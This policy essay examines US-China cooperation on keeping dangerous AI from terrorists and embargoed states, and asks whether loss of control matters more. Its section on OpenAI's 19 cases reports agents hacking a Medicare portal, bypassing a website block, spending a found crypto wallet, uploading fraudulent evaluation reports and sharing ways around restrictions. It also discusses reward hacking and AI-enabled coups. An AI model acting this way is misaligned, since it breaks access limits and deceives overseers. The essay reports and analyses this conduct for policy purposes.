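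Biology may favour the attacker more than software does. Once a software company has written a fix, it can send it to every customer at almost no cost. A vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and then has to be given to people one at a time, while the disease spreads by itself. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* gives three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability: the possible harm is especially severe, other measures are not enough on their own, and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. A model that could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen clearly meets the first condition and probably the second. A closed model can also meet the third, since its developer can still give verified virologists fuller access. For an open-weight model, the only reliable restriction is to withhold the weights from everyone, including researchers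 who would use them well.

The case for long restriction is weaker for most hacking tools, because defenders need the same skills to find and repair flaws. Giving defenders a short head start makes sense for these tools, and Anthropic, Google and Z.ai have tried roughly that.

Toner supports limited delay of this kind. She values the current lag between closed and open models and favours "targeted nonproliferation efforts" to extend it, perhaps by a year or two, which she suspects is all that many advocates want. If a government held back a model with dangerous biological skills until most DNA suppliers screened their orders, and the danger turned out to be overestimated, researchers would lose some months of access, whereas releasing the model too early could not be undone.

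## Do the United States and China share an interest in denying AI to terrorists?

Holding back a dangerous model for a year or two works only if every developer able to build one cooperates, and nearly all of those developers are American or Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues think both governments already have reason to cooperate. Neither country would gain if terrorists or unstable states obtained AI that could help them make a pandemic pathogen or shut down a power grid, and either could be attacked. The researchers therefore argue that each country should guard its own chips and model weights, even if the two disagree about other things.

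Some of this requires no trust at all. China can lock up the weights of a Chinese model for its own safety without believing any American promise. But a country acting alone will probably guard too little, because much of the benefit of its precautions goes to others. Suppose that publishing a certain model would bring China $15 billion in trade and influence, and that terrorists using it would do $10 billion of expected damage in China and $10 billion in the United States. These numbers are invented. For China alone, publishing is worthwhile:

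15 − 10 = +$5 billion

For the two countries together, it is not:

15 − 20 = −$5 billion

An American company's release could have the same effect in reverse. Both countries would be better off if each held back its dangerous models as long as the other did too, but that takes some kind of understanding and a way for each to tell whether the other is keeping to it.

### Nunn-Lugar and other precedents

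The main precedent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in late 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, feared that thieves or corrupt officers would get hold of some of the roughly 30,000 Soviet nuclear warheads. Their law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year to help the successor states secure and dismantle weapons. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 20 bombs, out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all the warheads they had inherited.

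A shared interest doesn't explain why Russia began accepting American help to secure its nuclear weapons only in the 1990s. Washington and Moscow had the same interest in keeping warheads from terrorists in 1985, but the Soviet government would hardly have let Americans pay for the locks on its depots. By 1992 Russia could not reliably pay its own guards, it needed foreign money, and it no longer treated the United States as an enemy. The two countries also had recent practice in inspecting each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty. The nuclear material was in known places, where better physical security made a difference. When relations worsened, Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on its territory a year or so later, although the danger from terrorists remained.

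China in 2026 is in nearly the opposite position. It can pay its own guards, sees the United States as its chief rival, and has good reason to keep American experts out of its AI labs.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a more encouraging precedent in one respect, because rivals negotiated it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. But China denounced the treaty as a superpower plot to keep a nuclear monopoly, and did not join until 1992. China makes a similar complaint about AI, accusing the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

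The United States and China have also cooperated on nuclear security on a small scale. An exchange between their weapons laboratories in the 1990s collapsed amid accusations of Chinese spying. In 2016 they opened a training centre in Beijing, and in 2018 they helped move about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium back to China from a research reactor in northern Nigeria, a region where Boko Haram was active. The Nigerian operation is probably the closest precedent for what advocates want in AI, but it involved one small stock of metal, which can't be copied the way an AI model can.

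### Proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Two American and two Chinese participants have published essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Three of the participants respond in their essays to the fourth, an American named Chan.

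Chan makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on common safety guidelines, including limits on the information models provide about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Otherwise, a terrorist who couldn't get help from an American model could try a Chinese one, a problem he calls "safety arbitrage". They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as their prompts and patterns of behaviour. And they could set up emergency channels, in case a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

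Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these ideas and also proposes screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. He is less hopeful, because biological laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes arms control easier. He expects such efforts to succeed only if the major powers share a purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist.

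On the Chinese side, Qi Haotian agrees that cooperation is feasible if it starts with specific dangers and proceeds in small steps. The two countries could adopt similar safeguards in parallel, arrange limited exchanges between regulators and research institutions, and work through hypothetical crises together. He also wants cooperation to help developing countries govern AI, and opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

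Zheng Lefeng would extend understandings between the United States and China into a multilateral system. He proposes reviving official talks focused on non-state actors, agreeing on red lines, and using the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI to clarify each state's duty to prevent misuse. He calls this "non-proliferation" but rejects "comprehensive technology denial regimes".

The four authors agree on much of what models should refuse to do. None of them proposes that the two countries jointly register or track AI chips, and the Chinese authors clearly don't want a system that limits how widely ordinary AI spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues could cite the essays to support their AI security measures, but the essays offer little support for compute security.

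### Official talks in 2026

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

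Terrorist access to AI came up most directly at the Beijing summit in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Semafor). He also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, and that Washington would put "U.S. values" into the practices and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

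Beijing described the same talks in much broader terms. Five days later, its foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments that would help AI contribute to human progress and "common welfare", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman's statement did not mention non-state actors.

In September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent told Axios that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). On 20 September he proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that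 these controls are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". Neither mentions non-state actors when describing the dialogue or the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

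Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange, if it happened, would be useful against misuse. But he warned that "our interests will not always coincide", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued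 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome on AI | Did officials name non-state actors? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to hold official talks | Bessent did, China's foreign ministry did not |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Not in describing either one |
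| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent | No |

Over the year the talks therefore shifted from terrorists to what the two governments might do to each other by accident. The channel could still help against non-state actors, since Chan had proposed a similar one for that purpose. But Bessent's remarks in May are the only public evidence that the governments have discussed denying AI to terrorists.

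Chinese officials recognise the danger. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 warns that extremist groups and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also lists AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks among the dangers the two countries share. So Beijing probably isn't indifferent to terrorists, even though it didn't mention them at the summits. It may prefer broader language that does not commit it to restricting anything.

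### Open weights and chips

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which Beijing sees as a way to spread Chinese technology abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any American pressure to restrict these models as a disguised attempt to hold China back.

American policy gives Beijing little reason to change its mind. The Trump administration also encourages open models, and in September Bessent said the United States needed more of them to counter China's, ABC News reports. As in the $15 billion example, each government sees the gains from publishing models as its own, while the risk is shared with everyone else. Some compromise seems possible, since the Chinese developer Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but nobody has publicly proposed a length of delay that both governments would accept.

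Cooperation on chips is even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want each country to track its AI chips, but American law is designed to keep most of the best ones out of China. A complete Chinese register would show Washington which smuggled chips had arrived and who was using them, but if Beijing kept it private, the United States could not check it. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for both chip controls and cooperation with China on safety, the state-run *Global Times* described his essay as a "Cold War playbook".

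For these reasons, MacCarthy and Schonander would leave chip controls and limits on open models out of the talks. They want technical experts to share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested seeking agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. MacCarthy and Schonander's smaller agenda is much more likely to survive, but it excludes restrictions on chips and model weights, the two policies on which nonproliferation mainly depends.

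### Suspicion about motives

Some Americans who support the talks see them as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that without dialogue Washington would lose its ability to understand China's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it" (quoted in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remark is public, so Chinese officials can read it too. Senator Richard Blumenthal worries that China would use the talks to take from the US, and told Semafor that they would probably involve intellectual property theft.

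Washington has also kept China away from the best defensive tools. Project Glasswing included no Chinese institution, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both Mythos and the public version, Fable, though it later lifted the controls on Fable. The refusals are understandable, because a model that finds flaws for a Chinese bank could also find them for Chinese military hackers. Chinese users still benefit when Mythos helps fix flaws in widely used software such as Firefox, so this defensive work serves the shared interest without requiring Washington to give China the model.

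Sharing information about attackers is awkward when some of them work for one of the two governments, as the Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 did. Washington would not want to tell Beijing how it detects such groups, and it may use the same methods against criminals. Qi makes the related point that state and non-state activity are not fully separate.

### Who counts as a terrorist?

The United States lists Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis as terrorist groups. China does not, and in 2024 it hosted Hamas and other Palestinian factions for talks. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. China considers the group a serious threat, and has cited terrorism to justify mass detentions of Uyghurs.

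These disagreements would affect even a modest exchange of information. If Chinese police asked OpenAI or Anthropic about a suspected terrorist's account, the suspect might be a peaceful activist, so neither company could safely hand over the prompts. The UN Security Council's list of groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State would not fully settle who counts as a terrorist, because it still includes the East Turkestan Islamic Movement.

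The United States and China both consider Islamic State a terrorist group. It claimed a 2022 attack on a Kabul hotel popular with Chinese visitors. An arrangement limited to a few groups that both governments consider terrorists would leave out many that worry Washington, but it would cover some of those most likely to want mass casualties.

### Does the interest extend to arms-embargoed states?

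The case for a shared interest in denying AI to arms-embargoed states is much weaker, because the United States would be asking China to help enforce a list that includes China.

Iran is the best example of agreement. At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Trump spoke of that mutual interest again in Shenzhen. But a government can oppose an Iranian bomb because it might start a war and cut off oil shipments, and still be willing to sell Iran computers. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, has been allied with North Korea since 1961, and calls Russia a close strategic partner.

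China's record on North Korea is mixed. It voted for the 2017 UN sanctions that ban exports of servers and chips to the country, but it abstained in March 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. China has put rivalry ahead of nonproliferation before. American intelligence concluded that in the early 1980s it helped Pakistan, a partner against India, develop nuclear weapons.

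China's interest in denying AI to others probably depends on what the AI can do. A North Korean programme that used an advanced model to design a contagious pathogen would threaten China, because the two countries share a long border. A Russian data centre that helps the army fight in Ukraine threatens China very little, and Chinese companies profit from supplying it. The United States and China could plausibly share an interest in keeping the most dangerous biological capabilities from smaller states, but a shared interest in denying those states chips is implausible, at least in Russia's case. Hendrycks and colleagues group terrorists with small pariah states, but Beijing has much less reason to treat them alike.

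### Small steps that would test the claim

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The easiest test would be to specify which incidents require an alert, and whether a terrorist plot that used an AI model is one of them. Sun and his Tsinghua colleague Zhou Bo both want clear conditions for using the channel. Officials could then rehearse with Chan's example of an attack made to look as if it came from the other country, to learn at least whether anyone answers.

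The United States and China could also share information about a single case. An American developer that had closed accounts linked to Islamic State could describe the pattern of requests, without names, to the US government, which could pass the description to the Chinese government. If Chinese developers found similar accounts and reported back, the arrangement could continue with other groups that both governments recognise as terrorist.

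Open-weight models offer a more demanding test of this shared interest. Each government could require its developers to give models similar virology exams before publishing the weights, and confirm to the other that the exams had taken place. Neither side would need to reveal the model or give up any chips. A passing result would prove little about a government's commitment, but if a company withheld a commercially valuable model because of its result, that would be good evidence that its government took the danger seriously. The two countries could take the same approach to screening DNA orders.

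To help keep AI from arms-embargoed states, Beijing could investigate Runli Tech, the Chinese reseller that advertises servers with American AI chips to Russian customers. Beijing would lose some goodwill in Moscow, so an investigation would be more convincing than another joint statement.

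## Does the focus on rogue states and terrorists misplace the main risks?

Even if Washington and Beijing kept every dangerous model from terrorists, the two governments and a few companies would still hold the most capable systems. Some critics think, for different reasons, that most of the danger comes from these governments and companies. Several still support parts of the nonproliferation programme.

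### Who has the strongest AI

By Epoch AI's estimate, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, an average of about 2 million H100 equivalents each:

15,000,000 × 0.71 ÷ 5 ≈ 2.1 million

A terrorist group would need about 40 H100s to run the open-weight model Kimi K3, and the model would be months behind the frontier. Imran Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, points out that two of the year's most prominent AI incidents involved an American company's own agents and no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. Chinese state-sponsored hackers also used an American model, Claude, in 2025, and they were caught by Anthropic rather than through an export rule.

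Having a lot of compute doesn't make a company dangerous. Microsoft has far more compute than Boko Haram, but it doesn't want to start an epidemic. The difference in compute matters only if a well-meaning developer could cause a catastrophe by accident, or if someone with worse motives controls one of the strongest systems.

### A careful developer's own model

The accident these critics fear most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and are hard to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it makes little difference who builds a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to give it the goals its makers intend.

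Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, describes how ordinary training could teach a model to cheat. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If the grader misses an instance of cheating, training reinforces it. "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway," he wrote in September, as quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A company could train such a model even if it guarded its weights perfectly.

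Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree about the danger, and two of the risks they describe require neither a terrorist nor an embargoed state. They write that if people began a full-speed intelligence recursion, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They also fear that societies could come to depend on automated decisions they can no longer reverse.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

In 2026 critics of this focus gained real examples of AI agents misbehaving. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. According to Khalid, nearly 700 agents coordinated the intrusion and then covered their tracks. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents, which listed 19 by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

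The best-documented case is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the Australian agency responsible, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later.

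OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He was angrier that the company took too long to reveal the incident, a complaint reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

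In another case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning, but it went ahead. The automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, which is the weakness Bengio describes. A third model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and spent some of it to finish its task. In the latest case, on 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

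These cases meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents clearly acted against their developer's intentions, but there is no sign that OpenAI was unable to stop them once it noticed. They used forbidden means to pursue tasks that people had given them, and the known damage was small. Nothing published suggests that they planned to take power. The delays in noticing are more worrying, because a developer can't stop behaviour it hasn't seen.

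The 19 disclosed cases are a poor measure of how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and 19 cases in even one billion is about one in 53 million. But a single case can involve hundreds of agents, and reviewers find only what they know how to recognise. Comparing companies by their published cases would also be unfair, because a developer that disclosed nothing would look safest.

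Disclosure has not been entirely voluntary. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had swapped ways of getting around their restrictions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known for weeks without disclosing it publicly. The company acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published.

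### Racing

A developer that knows its models misbehave might still continue developing them if it fears being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI, in which each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how many precautions it skipped. The danger tends to rise with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

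The model supports part of each side's argument. If extra teams make a race more dangerous, export controls that keep some out reduce the danger. But the mutual observation that MAIM relies on could make the remaining competitors less careful, unless the threat of sabotage restrains them.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that:

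0.10 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 33,000

Events in 2026 offer some evidence that competition weakens caution. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Donald Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A large lead is normally a reason to think that slowing down is safe. The effect of commercial pressure is harder to judge. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, though other groups took over the team's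 duties.

But OpenAI did pause training of its latest models in September, its second halt in three months, and resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off frontier models from the internet during training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in the summer that it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. A leading company can therefore stop for a short time without losing its position, but short pauses provide almost no evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

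### Seizing power and keeping secrets

The people who control an obedient AI could themselves be the danger, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required soldiers, police and officials, and an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did their work, a head of government or company executive would need far fewer people to cooperate. The paper warns especially about systems that are secretly loyal to one person, and about leaders with exclusive access to the most capable models. A terrorist with an old open-weight model is very unlikely to overthrow a major government this way, but someone with privileged access to frontier models might.

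Khalid describes a relevant dispute in the United States. In February the White House told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic after the company refused to permit every lawful government use of its models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but a judge blocked the label in August. Khalid also cites press reports that by June the National Security Agency was preparing to use Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking. None of this was a coup, and the court's intervention suggests that ordinary checks still work. But a government that decides who may have advanced AI also has a strong interest in using it.

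Kapoor and Narayanan fear that nonproliferation would give such a government lasting new powers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's expanded surveillance. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalized any distribution of bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The episode suggests that fear of terrorism can produce very broad proposals and that legislatures can narrow them.

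A related problem is that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how models behave, although companies have good reasons to hide their weights and some security details. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki suggests that a policy that relies on public trust in a few approved holders should require them to report their failures. That silence had nothing to do with nonproliferation, so it is not evidence that nonproliferation policy causes concealment.

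### Are terrorists the real concern?

Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation are more worried about AI itself than they let on. When she presses them, she often finds that they fear an AI takeover at least as much as misuse. She says that takeover and very fast progress sound "wacky", whereas stopping hackers and bioterrorists "sounds more respectable". She calls the misuse argument a "fig leaf" in such cases, and thinks it makes the people who use it less credible.

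This is an impression from conversations, and nobody appears to have surveyed advocates about their motives. Toner also exempts Hendrycks and colleagues, who seem sincere to her. Their paper devotes a whole part to loss of control, so they are not hiding it.

An advocate's private fears can affect which policy makes sense, though not whether a policy works. Someone who mainly fears terrorists should target a fixed capability, while someone who mainly fears AI takeover should target the most advanced systems. Toner says her case against nonproliferation does not apply to takeover. She doubts that society can adapt to machines more capable than people as it does to new weapons.

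### The case for concentrating on terrorists

Advocates of nonproliferation can reply that companies and governments are much easier to restrain than terrorist groups. OpenAI has offices, owners and customers. It had to answer to the Australian government, and it changed how it trains models. Boko Haram would not answer to a government or change its practices in this way. Denying such groups a capability may be the only reliable way to keep them from using it.

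Numbers strengthen the point. Suppose that ten well-run organisations have a dangerous model, and that each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Suppose instead that a million people have it, and that each has only a one-in-a-million chance. The probabilities are invented, but the result is striking:

- ten organisations: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- a million people: 1 − 0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

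Widespread access can be more dangerous than access restricted to a few organisations, even when each person is 10,000 times less likely to cause harm than each organisation.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that, in the areas they fear most, attackers have a natural advantage. Power grids and water systems may run for years on software that their operators cannot easily update, and an electrical transformer that an attacker burns out can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that technologies that favour defenders should spread widely, but would restrict those that favour attackers and could cause harm on a huge scale.

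Wide access may also increase the risk of losing control of AI. In 2023 somebody told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it achieved nothing. A far more capable open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards and told to survive and spread, might be harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could fund itself as North Korea does, by stealing cryptocurrency. In this scenario a single reckless person could release an agent that nobody can recall, so withholding dangerous weights defends against runaway AI as well as terrorism.

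*Superintelligence Strategy* covers the risks that most concern the critics, but under other headings. It treats rival states, terrorists and loss of control as three separate threats. It proposes deterrence to prevent both a reckless race and a bid for world domination, and rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because the project might end in catastrophe. The paper also calls for close monitoring whenever AI automates AI research.

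Superintelligence Strategy does address the larger risks, but its remedy for them, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is doubtful. MAIM can restrain a government only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. OpenAI, which had complete records of its own agents, took almost two months to record the Medicare breach. A foreign intelligence service might spot a huge new data centre, but it would probably struggle to see that a model inside was learning to deceive its developers.

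The critique applies better to the parts of the strategy that governments have adopted. American export rules, which mainly burden China and the countries that chips pass through to get there, barely address how a company in California should supervise its own agents.

### Likelihood and severity

Misuse has caused far more harm so far. Tech Against Terrorism's cases of AI-assisted plots and attacks involve more than 70 deaths, whereas OpenAI's 19 cases are not known to have killed anyone. But past deaths are a poor guide to a catastrophe that would happen only once.

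Forecasts are the main alternative. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate various risks by 2100. It defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
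| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups considered AI the greater danger. In the superforecasters' estimates, the gap between the two risks grew from less than threefold for a catastrophe to 38-fold for extinction. This gives the critics only weak support, because a state or a careless laboratory could release an engineered pathogen, and a disaster caused by AI need not involve loss of control. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and even after months of exchanging arguments, the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

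Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Asked about the next 30 years, 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share had that much concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. The median estimate was 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. But the median was 5% when the question covered such an outcome from AI advances in general, which should be at least as likely. Researchers evidently take the danger seriously, but their estimates are too inconsistent to show which risk is larger.

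The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts that Bengio chairs, does not rank these risks. Its second edition, published in February 2026, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working independently. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Agents have since broken into several computer systems without permission, which makes the judgement about loss of control look somewhat dated. However, hacking a statistics portal is much easier than escaping the control of a developer determined to prevent it.

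On this evidence, terrorist misuse is the more immediate danger, and loss of control is probably the more severe one. How much weight each deserves depends partly on how soon AI can do its own research, and experts' estimates of that differ by decades.

### What policy can change

A smaller risk may deserve more attention if governments know how to reduce it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The table extends their median answers to ten years, assuming the yearly chance stays constant.

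| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI matched leading virologists on a difficult test | 0.3% | 3% |
| After it did | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with DNA screening and strict safeguards on models | 0.4% | 4% |

These experts thought two fairly ordinary measures could remove most of the added danger. Their estimates cover accidents as well as attacks, and the experts may be too hopeful about safeguards, which would have to include keeping the relevant models' weights private. Even so, the estimates are a good reason to work on misuse now.

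No comparably specific forecast seems to exist for loss of control. Researchers disagree about whether better training and monitoring would be enough to prevent it, and governments cannot test the worst case. Some steps are nevertheless clear from the 2026 incidents. OpenAI now blocks live internet access during training and evaluation and monitors all such runs for misbehaviour, both of which it could have done before June.

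### Measures that help with more than one risk

Protecting model weights is useful whether one worries more about theft, a model escaping control, or executives misusing it. Limits on data transfer that slow a thief also slow a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. An AI agent working inside a company resembles an employee with a valid login, so the usual defences against disloyal staff apply to it. Requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions also makes it harder for an executive to use a model secretly.

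| Measure | Terrorist misuse | Loss of control | Abuse by those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Helps | Helps | Can make it worse if very few people have access |
| Requiring two people to approve sensitive access | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps |
| Reporting incidents promptly | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Withholding dangerous open weights | Helps | Helps against agents that someone releases deliberately | Can make it worse |
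| Screening DNA orders | Helps | Helps against one route to mass harm | Little effect |
| Chip export controls | Little direct effect | May help if they reduce racing | Little effect at home |

Some conflicts remain. Hendrycks and colleagues want great powers to leave their AI projects open to sabotage, but guarding against runaway models requires developers to contain them as tightly as they can. Withholding weights also keeps them from independent researchers who might notice that a model is deceptive. Governments could reduce this problem by giving outside examiners access to the models on the developer's premises.

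Chip tracking may be more useful against the risks that critics emphasise than against terrorists. Toner doubts that features built into chips could stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI.
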